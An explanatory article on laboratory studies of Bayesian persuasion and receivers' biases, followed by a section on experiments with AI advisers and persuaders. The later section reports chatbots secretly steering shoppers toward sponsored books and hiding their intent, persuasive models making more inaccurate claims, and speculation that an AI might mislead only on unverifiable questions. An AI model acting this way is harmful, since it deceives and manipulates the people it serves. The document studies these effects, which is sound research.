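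An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 if she correctly guesses the color of a ball drawn at random, and the sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red, whatever the ball's actual color. Red corresponds to guilt, with a prior probability of 1/3.

The sender first announced how likely he was to send each of three messages (red, blue or empty) for each color of ball. This announcement bound him with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the session. If it didn't bind him, he saw the ball and could secretly change his plan, like the leader who can interfere with the central bank's report. In half of the sessions he could send any message. In the other half he couldn't lie. He could send the red message only if the ball was red and the blue message only if it was blue, but he could always send the empty message.

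Receivers responded more to the sender's announced plan when it was more binding. In the sessions where senders could lie, receivers guessed red more often if the plan made red more than 50% likely than if it didn't. The difference was 40 percentage points when senders always had to follow the plan, and 6 points when they had to follow it only 20% of the time. In the sessions where senders couldn't lie, the differences were 56 and 14 points.

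So on average people neither ignored the commitment nor trusted it blindly. But when senders could lie and the announcement was binding only 20% of the time, a rational receiver would never have guessed red. Every receiver in those sessions who departed from the rational pattern was therefore too easy to persuade, because the only possible mistake was to guess red.

### How much evidence people demand

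*Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) looks more closely at receivers in a simpler version of the game, with 70 subjects, full commitment and no empty message. Fréchette and colleagues looked for the threshold that best explained each receiver's guesses, where she guesses red if the true posterior is above the threshold. A rational receiver's threshold is 50%.

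Most receivers were consistent. A single threshold explained every guess for 46% of them, and more than four-fifths of the guesses for 89%. But the thresholds varied widely. About a quarter of receivers were within 5 points of the threshold that a rational receiver would have shown in the same rounds. The rest demanded either too much evidence or too little.

With a prior of 1/3, a threshold of 70% corresponds to conservatism of about χ = 0.55. But a receiver could also have this threshold because she resented the sender's attempt to steer her, or because she was just cautious about guessing red.

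As a group, the receivers guessed red only 57% of the time when red was at least 50% likely, and 11% of the time when it was less likely. Some guessed blue even after conclusive evidence of red. This reluctance to guess red is the kind of mistake that can protect a receiver.

The same people also partly took messages at face value, a mistake that helps the sender. The color of a message shouldn't matter once its true posterior is known, but when red was at least 50% likely, receivers guessed red 62% of the time after a red message and 38% after a blue one. When red was less than 50% likely, they guessed red 21% of the time after a red message and 5% after a blue one.

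### What the mistakes cost

Fréchette and colleagues use the correlation between the color of the ball and the receiver's guess to measure how much receivers learn. The correlation is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if every guess is right. They calculate it once from the actual guesses and once from the guesses a rational receiver would have made after the same messages.

| Senders | Theory | Rational receiver facing the actual senders | Actual receivers |
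|---|---|---|---|
| Could lie, 80% commitment | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Could lie, full commitment | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Couldn't lie, 80% commitment | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Couldn't lie, full commitment | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The last two columns compare people with a rational receiver facing the same senders. People's mistakes reduced the correlation by about a third when senders could lie and had full commitment, and by less when senders couldn't lie. This comparison could not have shown a benefit from mistakes, because it holds the senders' behavior fixed.

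Correlation is also an imperfect guide to earnings, because a receiver can learn something by that measure without earning more. With full commitment, the sender's theoretical optimum gives a correlation of 0.50, but the receiver is right only two-thirds of the time, the same as if she always guessed blue.

### Whether senders had a reason to reveal more

To find out how people's mistakes affect the sender's incentives, Fréchette and colleagues estimated how often typical receivers in their sample would guess red after a given message, then worked out the sender's most profitable plan.

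When senders could lie, the most profitable plan would have given a rational receiver a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50. The sender would send the red message for every red ball and for about 37% of blue balls instead of 50%. A red message would then make red about 57% likely, and a rational receiver would be right 75% of the time instead of 67%. Even a mixture of skeptical, rational and gullible people therefore gives the sender a reason to provide stronger evidence than he would give a purely rational audience.

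The people themselves would gain much less from it. If they guessed red 62% of the time after a red message and 5% after a blue one, as in the simpler version of the game, they would be right about 70% of the time. That is only 3 percentage points more than a receiver who is rational and whose sender knows it. This is a rough estimate, because the 62% is an average over red messages of different strengths.

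Senders who could lie revealed less than the theory predicts. With full commitment, about 35% of their plans gave the receiver almost no information, 25% were close to the theoretical optimum, 19% were almost completely truthful and the rest were hard to classify. Fréchette and colleagues attribute the uninformative plans to what they call commitment blindness, where a sender announces what he would say if he couldn't commit at all. If such a sender can lie, he announces that he will always say red.

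A commitment-blind sender who can't lie instead reveals everything, like the sellers who can prove their quality at no cost. Fréchette and colleagues identified commitment-blind senders in the sessions with 80% commitment by comparing the plans they announced with what they did after seeing the ball. About 30% of the plans were commitment-blind when senders could lie, and 33% when they couldn't.

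When senders couldn't lie, they gave a rational receiver a correlation of 0.77. The most profitable plan against the actual receivers would have given 0.75, and the most profitable plan against rational ones would have given 0.50. Receivers' mistakes could explain why senders were so open, but so could commitment-blindness, because commitment-blind senders would have revealed everything to any audience. Fréchette and colleagues calculate that even if every sender had responded perfectly to receivers' mistakes, those mistakes could explain only 35% of the difference in openness between senders who could lie and those who couldn't. Much of the extra information probably came from senders' own mistakes.

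Fréchette and colleagues considered using computerized Bayesian receivers, which would have supplied the missing half of the comparison. They decided against it because they wanted to study what senders believe about how people interpret messages, and because a Bayesian computer would have been hard to explain to the senders.

### Making receivers harder to persuade

Another treatment comes closer to testing whether senders reveal more to receivers who are harder to persuade. Fréchette and colleagues recruited 72 more subjects for a game with full commitment in which senders could lie. A receiver still earned $2 for correctly guessing blue, but only 67 cents for correctly guessing red. A rational receiver should now guess red only if it is at least 75% likely.

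A conservative receiver with χ = 0.6 would have the same threshold if the rewards for both colors were equal. The treatment therefore uses money to reproduce the stricter standard of proof that conservatism creates. In theory, the sender should now send the blue message for five-sixths of the blue balls instead of half of them. A receiver who guessed red only when it was at least 75% likely would then be right 89% of the time instead of 67%.

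Fréchette and colleagues measured the information senders provided as the average true posterior for red balls minus the average for blue ones. The theory predicts that this difference increases from 0.25 to 0.63. It actually rose from 0.30 to 0.42, a statistically significant increase but only about a third of the predicted one. The senders' task was the same in both treatments, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the increase.

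Much of the extra information may have been useless to the receivers. According to the working paper, 40% of the plans were close to the new optimum, but another 26% would have suited the old threshold and were too weak for the new one. These senders resemble the naive prosecutor. The correlation that a rational receiver with the new payoffs would have achieved did not rise significantly. A conservative receiver with χ = 0.6 would have made the same guesses, so by this measure it isn't clear that her resistance would have helped her.

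The treatment also made the resistance easy to anticipate, because the experimenters had set the payoffs that produced it. A sender facing a biased receiver would first have to discover the bias, which would vary from one receiver to the next, as the estimated thresholds did.

### Cards in envelopes

Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, used a simpler display and found that senders were more successful and receivers more rational. The sender has two red cards and three blue ones and puts each card into a red or a blue envelope. The computer picks one of the five envelopes. The receiver sees how the sender filled the envelopes and the color of the chosen one, then guesses the color of the card inside. The receiver earns a point for a correct guess, and the sender earns a point if the receiver guesses red.

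In the textbook solution, the sender puts both red cards and two of the blue ones in red envelopes. A red envelope is then equally likely to hold either color, and the theory assumes that the receiver guesses red. If real receivers guess red less than 75% of the time, the sender does better by putting only one blue card in a red envelope. Receivers should then reliably guess red for three envelopes out of five, whereas four red envelopes would get fewer than three guesses of red on average.

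| Cards in red envelopes | Chance that a red envelope holds a red card | Correct guesses by a rational receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Two red, two blue | 50% | 60% |
| Two red, one blue | 67% | 80% |
| Two red | 100% | 100% |

In the main sessions, 84 students at the University of Arizona played 80 paid rounds for 25 cents a point. By the end, about 70% of the senders chose to put one blue card with the two red ones. Nguyen helped them by limiting them to four strategies and showing them how much each had earned on average. In earlier pilot sessions with 60 students, six strategies and only 16 paid rounds, the senders seemed to choose at random.

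A receiver facing the popular strategy can be right 80% of the time, compared with 60% under the textbook one. She gains because the sender can't count on her to guess red when red and blue are equally likely. But declining to guess red in that case isn't a mistake, and the gain is this large only because the sender can't divide a card. If he could, he would add just enough of the second blue card to leave red slightly more likely than blue, and almost all her gain would disappear.

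Nguyen's receivers guessed as the theory predicts in 91% of rounds. Lu (2017), in *Discussion of "Bayesian Persuasion"*, gives a similar figure. The receivers in the ball experiment did much worse, perhaps because they had to work with percentages. Someone who can see that two of the three cards in red envelopes are red has little need for Bayes' rule. If conservatism depends this much on presentation, a sender may be able to weaken it by presenting his evidence more simply.

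Nguyen compares the players with the theoretical prediction and with each other's past results. The experiment therefore shows that senders can learn to offer more than the textbook minimum, but it did not include a group of receivers whose bias could have earned them more.

According to Fréchette and colleagues, Au and Li's *Bayesian Persuasion and Reciprocity Concern* (2018) had senders choose posteriors directly, so receivers did not have to calculate them. Au and Li were studying reciprocity, the wish to reward generous treatment and punish unfair treatment. A receiver who rejected weak evidence in such a game might be punishing the sender for offering so little. She could be as hard to persuade as a conservative receiver without making any error in her beliefs.

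Fréchette and colleagues also describe an experiment by Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov (2019) in which senders kept more of the gains when they influenced receivers with information than when they offered them money.

### What a sender should show to a noisy audience

In the experiment by Tang and Ho (2021), *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, 400 online workers played the receiver and the experimenters played the sender. Each worker answered 20 questions about two urns, X and Y. The worker knew the chance that the game had selected urn X, the mix of red and blue balls in each urn, and the color of one ball from the selected urn, and then guessed which urn it was. Workers earned 50 cents, plus 3 cents for each correct guess.

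The prior probability of urn X was 40% for about half the workers and 20% for the others. Tang and Ho chose the mixes of balls so that both groups faced the same true posteriors after a red ball, from 20% to 90%. The groups guessed differently at the same true posterior, and in both groups the share choosing X rose gradually as the posterior increased. Rational workers would have guessed alike in both groups, switching to X at 50%.

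To explain this, Tang and Ho combine two departures from rationality. The worker's belief is a weighted average of the true posterior and a reference belief, as with de Clippel and Zhang's biased consumer. She then chooses with some randomness, making fewer errors as the stakes rise. After allowing for a share of workers who guess at random, this model had less than half the prediction error of the rational one on held-out data. This doesn't establish that the workers were conservative, because the model allows any reference belief, not just the prior.

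Tang and Ho then calculated the payoff of a sender who wants workers to choose X by multiplying the frequency of a red ball by the share of workers who chose X after seeing one. In theory, a sender facing rational receivers with a prior of 40% should aim for a posterior of 50%. With the actual workers, the sender's payoff would have been highest at a posterior between 60% and 70%. A rational receiver shown that evidence would be right between 73% and 83% of the time, compared with 60% at a posterior of 50%.

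Randomness alone can produce this effect. In the simplest version of the model, the receiver has the correct belief μ but chooses X with probability

1 / (1 + e^(β(1 − 2μ)))

where a larger β means less noise. At a posterior of 50%, she chooses X only half the time. A little more evidence makes her noticeably more likely to choose it, so the sender gives up some false red signals to make the remaining ones more persuasive. With β = 3.5, one of the values that Tang and Ho plot, his best posterior is about 70%. For a prior of 40%, this gives the following shares of correct guesses:

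| | Sender expects a rational receiver | Sender expects a noisy receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Rational receiver | 60% | 83% |
| Noisy receiver | 59% | 77% |

The noisy receiver does worse than the rational one in both columns. But she gets 77% right when the sender knows about her noise, while a rational receiver gets only 60% right when the sender knows she is rational. On these numbers, noise lowers her accuracy by 6 percentage points, and the sender's response to the noise raises it by 23.

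These four figures come from the model. An experiment that measured all of them would isolate the protective effect. Of the four, Tang and Ho measured only the sender's payoff with actual workers, and no sender in their experiment was trying to earn money or learning from the workers' choices. A real sender might not supply the extra evidence, since most senders in the ball experiment failed to find the best plan.

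### Silence and unsupported claims

Experiments generally find too little of the skepticism toward silence that should protect buyers. Fréchette and colleagues cite *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2020), an experiment in which senders could disclose verifiable information or stay silent. Receivers weren't skeptical enough when senders stayed silent, and senders responded by disclosing less.

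This matches the earlier model of the buyer who isn't skeptical enough about silence, and here too the mistake could only leave the receivers with less information. Studies of real markets have also found that sellers disclose less fully than the theory predicts. Fréchette and colleagues mention Mathios (2000) on nutrition labels for food and Jin and Leslie (2003) on restaurant hygiene grades.

People also tend to be too trusting when senders can say anything without penalty. According to Fréchette and colleagues, Cai and Wang (2006) found that senders revealed more than the cheap talk model predicts, and that receivers trusted them too much. In an experimental market run by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz (1999), theory predicted no trade with or without talk, but talk increased trade, partly because receivers were too credulous.

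Both results contradict the idea that people resist every persuader. The subjects who demanded too much evidence knew how the sender produced his messages. Receivers who had to infer this from the sender's motives more often erred in his favor. The theory of conservatism is about the first situation, but most advertising and sales talk looks more like the second.

### Two separate kinds of error

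In *The Errors behind Being Persuaded*, the economist Menglong Guan tries to measure strategic and probabilistic errors in the same people. A receiver makes a strategic error if she misjudges which policy for disclosing information a self-interested sender would use, and a probabilistic error if she misjudges what a signal from a given policy implies. Guan separates the sender's policy from the particular signal it produces, and asks receivers for their beliefs at different stages of the game.

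Guan finds that the two errors are similar in size, stable across settings and largely unrelated. Knowing that someone underreacts to evidence is therefore little help in predicting whether she will see through a sender's motives. Guan concludes that a theory of persuasion should include both errors but can mostly leave out how they interact.

In the courtroom example, a judge who fully trusts an investigation that the prosecutor can tamper with 20% of the time gets only 62% of her verdicts right. If she is also conservative, with χ = 0.5, the prosecutor has to design a stricter investigation to persuade her, and she gets 76% right despite his tampering. Her conservatism adds about 14 percentage points to her accuracy here, compared with 17 when she faces no tampering. This more than makes up for her misplaced trust, but Guan's results give no reason to think that trusting people are especially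 likely to be conservative.

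## Experiments with AI advisers and persuaders

Laboratory subjects demanded too much evidence from some persuaders and too little from others. These mistakes matter more with an AI adviser, which may have more information than the person it advises and can produce arguments faster than any human. Someone who underreacts to its advice benefits less when the advice is good, but may also be harder to manipulate.

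### How far people move toward AI advice

In a typical experiment on advice, a person makes an estimate, hears an adviser's estimate and then revises her own. The weight of advice is the fraction of the gap between the two estimates that she closes, from 0 if she ignores the adviser to 1 if she adopts his estimate. It resembles 1 − χ, but a weight below 1 isn't always a mistake, since someone whose adviser is no better than she is should often move only halfway. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 effect sizes and found that only information about the adviser's quality independently predicted how much weight people gave to advice.

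People don't judge AI only by its quality. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments and finds that consumers are, on average, mildly averse to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. It also argues that this aversion depends heavily on context, is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it. According to MIT Sloan's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025), people often prefer human decisions even when AI performs better, yet readily turn to AI to forecast stock trends.

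Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured how far AI advice moves people's beliefs. Their 377 participants each looked at 160 photographs of faces and stated the probability that the person was over 21. An image classifier, presented as an "AI Assistant", then indicated which side of 21 was more likely, and participants could revise their answers. Their beliefs were on the correct side of 50% in 61.8% of cases before the advice and 66.2% afterward. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, and 91% of the participants would have done better by adopting its answer.

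Half of the participants knew how accurate the AI was, but they updated in much the same way as the others. Updating also did not change over the 160 rounds, though participants went straight from one face to the next and so had little chance to learn how accurate the AI was.

The AI recognized 83% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under 21, which makes it possible to compare the average revisions with Bayes' rule:

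| Belief that the person is over 21 | AI's advice | Belief after the advice | Belief by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | 53% | 69% |
| About 55% | Under 21 | 47% | 23% |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |

People with moderate beliefs moved only a quarter to a third as far as they should have, which corresponds to χ of around 0.7. Those who had been almost certain moved too far. This calculation uses people's first answers as their priors and assumes that the AI's mistakes were unrelated to theirs. Since the first answers were right only 62% of the time, many of the people who were almost certain were probably overconfident, and a large revision may have been sensible. Still, a single χ can't describe both groups, and anyone who moves past the true posterior is no longer guaranteed that advice won't hurt her on average.

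### Ignoring some evidence completely

An average can also hide two very different responses. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 answers, participants learned whether the AI had been right and stated how likely it was to be right in future. On average, their beliefs moved about half as far as Bayes' rule implied. But 67% of the reports didn't move at all, and the rest moved about 95% as far as they should have. (Some of the unmoved reports may hide small changes that people rounded away, and the 95% leaves out every case in which someone failed to react, so it doesn't show that anyone reasons that well.)

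The difference matters to a persuader. Suppose a judge ignores half of all findings, chosen at random, and applies Bayes' rule to the rest. On average she moves halfway, like the judge with χ = 0.5. But stronger evidence wouldn't make her more likely to listen, so the prosecutor runs the same investigation as he would for a rational judge. He wins 30 convictions instead of 60. She is right 70% of the time, while the judge who always moves halfway is right 87% of the time.

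A receiver's inattention would protect her if she were more likely to respond to stronger evidence. Biswas and colleagues found that people were more likely to revise a belief when the AI's result was further from what they expected. But the participants were judging the AI's reliability, and no persuader chose what they saw.

### AI against expert persuaders

People can disregard a one-line recommendation, but a chatbot can answer their objections. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four preregistered experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with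 an AI about a non-political topic.

The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practiced against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The 19 canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

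| Human persuader | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

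These results don't show whether people underreact to AI. A policy opinion has no correct posterior to compare against, so a shift of 13 points could be too large or too small. The listeners also had nothing to gain from being accurate, and nobody told them their partner's goal.

The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants talked to the AI or to one of 18 canvassers about Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI also raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior were uncorrelated in that study, so a change in someone's opinion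 is a poor guide to what she will do.

People can think highly of an AI's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI or human adviser, or decided without advice. Participants found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human, and also more sycophantic. Donations were similar in all three groups.

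### Tailoring, accuracy and lasting effects

A persuader who knows a receiver's χ can choose exactly the evidence needed to persuade her. In the largest set of experiments, though, AI models gained little from information about their listeners. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Some models received the listener's initial opinion and her reasons for it, and others were trained with these and her demographic and political details. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion, and no method added more than 1 point.

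However, we can tell little about how strongly a person responds to evidence, her χ, from her age, party and opinion on immigration, so the result doesn't show that knowing χ would be useless. Unlike the prosecutor, these models also had no reason to provide only as much evidence as a listener needed.

General methods worked better. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a listener's mind the most. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points for open-source models, but much less for the leading commercial ones. This method is a crude way to learn how receivers respond. It learns mostly from other people's reactions, whereas the algorithm for learning χ tests one person repeatedly.

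Changes that made the models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to have caused the gains in persuasion, since telling a model to invent information made it no more persuasive.

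In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether this is because each claim adds something, because more claims make it more likely that one will appeal to the listener, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

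Moderate conservatism would be a weak defense in the last case. The judge with χ = 0.5 loses all her protection if she treats two copies of one report as independent evidence, and an AI can supply dozens of overlapping claims in a few minutes.

Much of the effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their 2026 participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. A single conversation may therefore have little lasting effect, but a persuader who needs only one vote, purchase or gift can ask for it immediately.

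### Decisions with a right answer

An experiment on whether persuasion leaves people better or worse off needs decisions that the researchers can score. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten quiz questions with two options each. A persuader argued for the right answer on a random half of the questions and for the wrong one on the rest. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The last column below averages the two kinds of question. DeepSeek's figures come from a later experiment with a different mix of questions.

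| Persuader | Correct without a persuader | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer | Average with the persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 70% | 78% | 62% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 82% | 55% | 69% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75% | 84% | 58% | 71% |

Claude was more persuasive than the humans, both when steering quiz takers toward right answers and when steering them toward wrong ones. On average, the quiz takers gained nothing from any of the persuaders, and those paired with DeepSeek did about 5 points worse than people who worked alone. Since they could have ignored the advice, they seem to have been too trusting. Both models are now old, and a stronger one could widen the gap in either direction.

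Quiz takers became more skeptical of Claude with experience. Claude began about 13 points more persuasive than the humans and lost about 1 point with each question. Nearly all of the decline came when it argued for a wrong answer. After quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, their overall rate of agreeing with Claude fell from 73% to 61%. Those who had the same experience with a human persuader were no less likely to follow that persuader afterward.

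This skepticism helped people reject bad advice without making them reject much good advice. But the experimenters decided which answer each persuader had to defend, so skepticism could help only by changing the quiz takers' choices. An AI that chose when to mislead might respond to skepticism by telling the truth more often, as in the theory, or by lying only about questions people couldn't check.

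### An AI with something to sell

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep, and secretly made a random fifth of the catalog "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. Others asked a chatbot, which in most versions had instructions to steer them toward those books.

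| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22% | 3% |
| Chatbot that only listed sponsored books first | 27% | 4% |
| Chatbot that persuaded | 61% | 18% |
| Chatbot that persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 35% |
| Chatbot that persuaded and hid its intent | 41% | 10% |

The accuracy column counts people who noticed no bias as zero. The warning and labels told shoppers about the conflict of interest, but the fall from 61% to 56% wasn't statistically significant. Disclosure can make a sender provide better evidence only if it makes the receiver harder to persuade, and here it barely did. Making the chatbot hide its sales effort reduced the number of people it persuaded by more than disclosure did. A seller who fears that customers will notice the pitch may therefore hold back more than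 one who only has to label his products.

Salvi and colleagues also offered people $1 in exchange for their book. Those whom the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely to take the money than the others, so their perceived payoff seems to have been just as high. But once they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Most of them still kept it, perhaps because a sponsored book can be a good one. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence that the AI redirected people's choices than that it left them worse off.

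### Language models in formal persuasion games

No AI in these experiments tried to estimate a listener's χ and adjust its evidence accordingly. Pan and colleagues tested their learning algorithm only on simulated receivers, whereas a language model would have to infer the bias from conversation, without knowing the listener's prior or payoffs.

Some researchers have had language models play persuasion games. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses models as both senders and receivers. The receiver's prior strongly affects how much the sender can gain, and larger models disclose information more as Bayesian persuasion theory predicts. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models in 62 settings with known theoretical solutions. Only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 came close enough to those solutions to pass. These two then played longer games in which the receiver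 could bargain over information instead of just reacting, and the results resembled those of ordinary bargaining. This fits the earlier finding that a receiver can hold out for better evidence over many cases. But a model trained on the literature may reproduce its solutions without being able to solve unfamiliar games.

Language models can also act as receivers. One prompt in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) instructs the model to update by Bayes' rule and always choose the action with the highest expected payoff. If the model followed these instructions, it could provide the rational receivers that Fréchette and colleagues left out of their experiment.

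A model without such instructions is a poor substitute for a conservative person. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) gave language models advice of known accuracy and compared their confidence afterward with that of an ideal Bayesian. The models reacted too strongly to advice that contradicted them, so weaker evidence is enough to persuade them, as with the judge who overreacts. A persuader who practiced on such models might therefore bring evidence too weak to persuade a conservative human, and an AI agent that negotiated or shopped for someone could be easier to exploit than that person.
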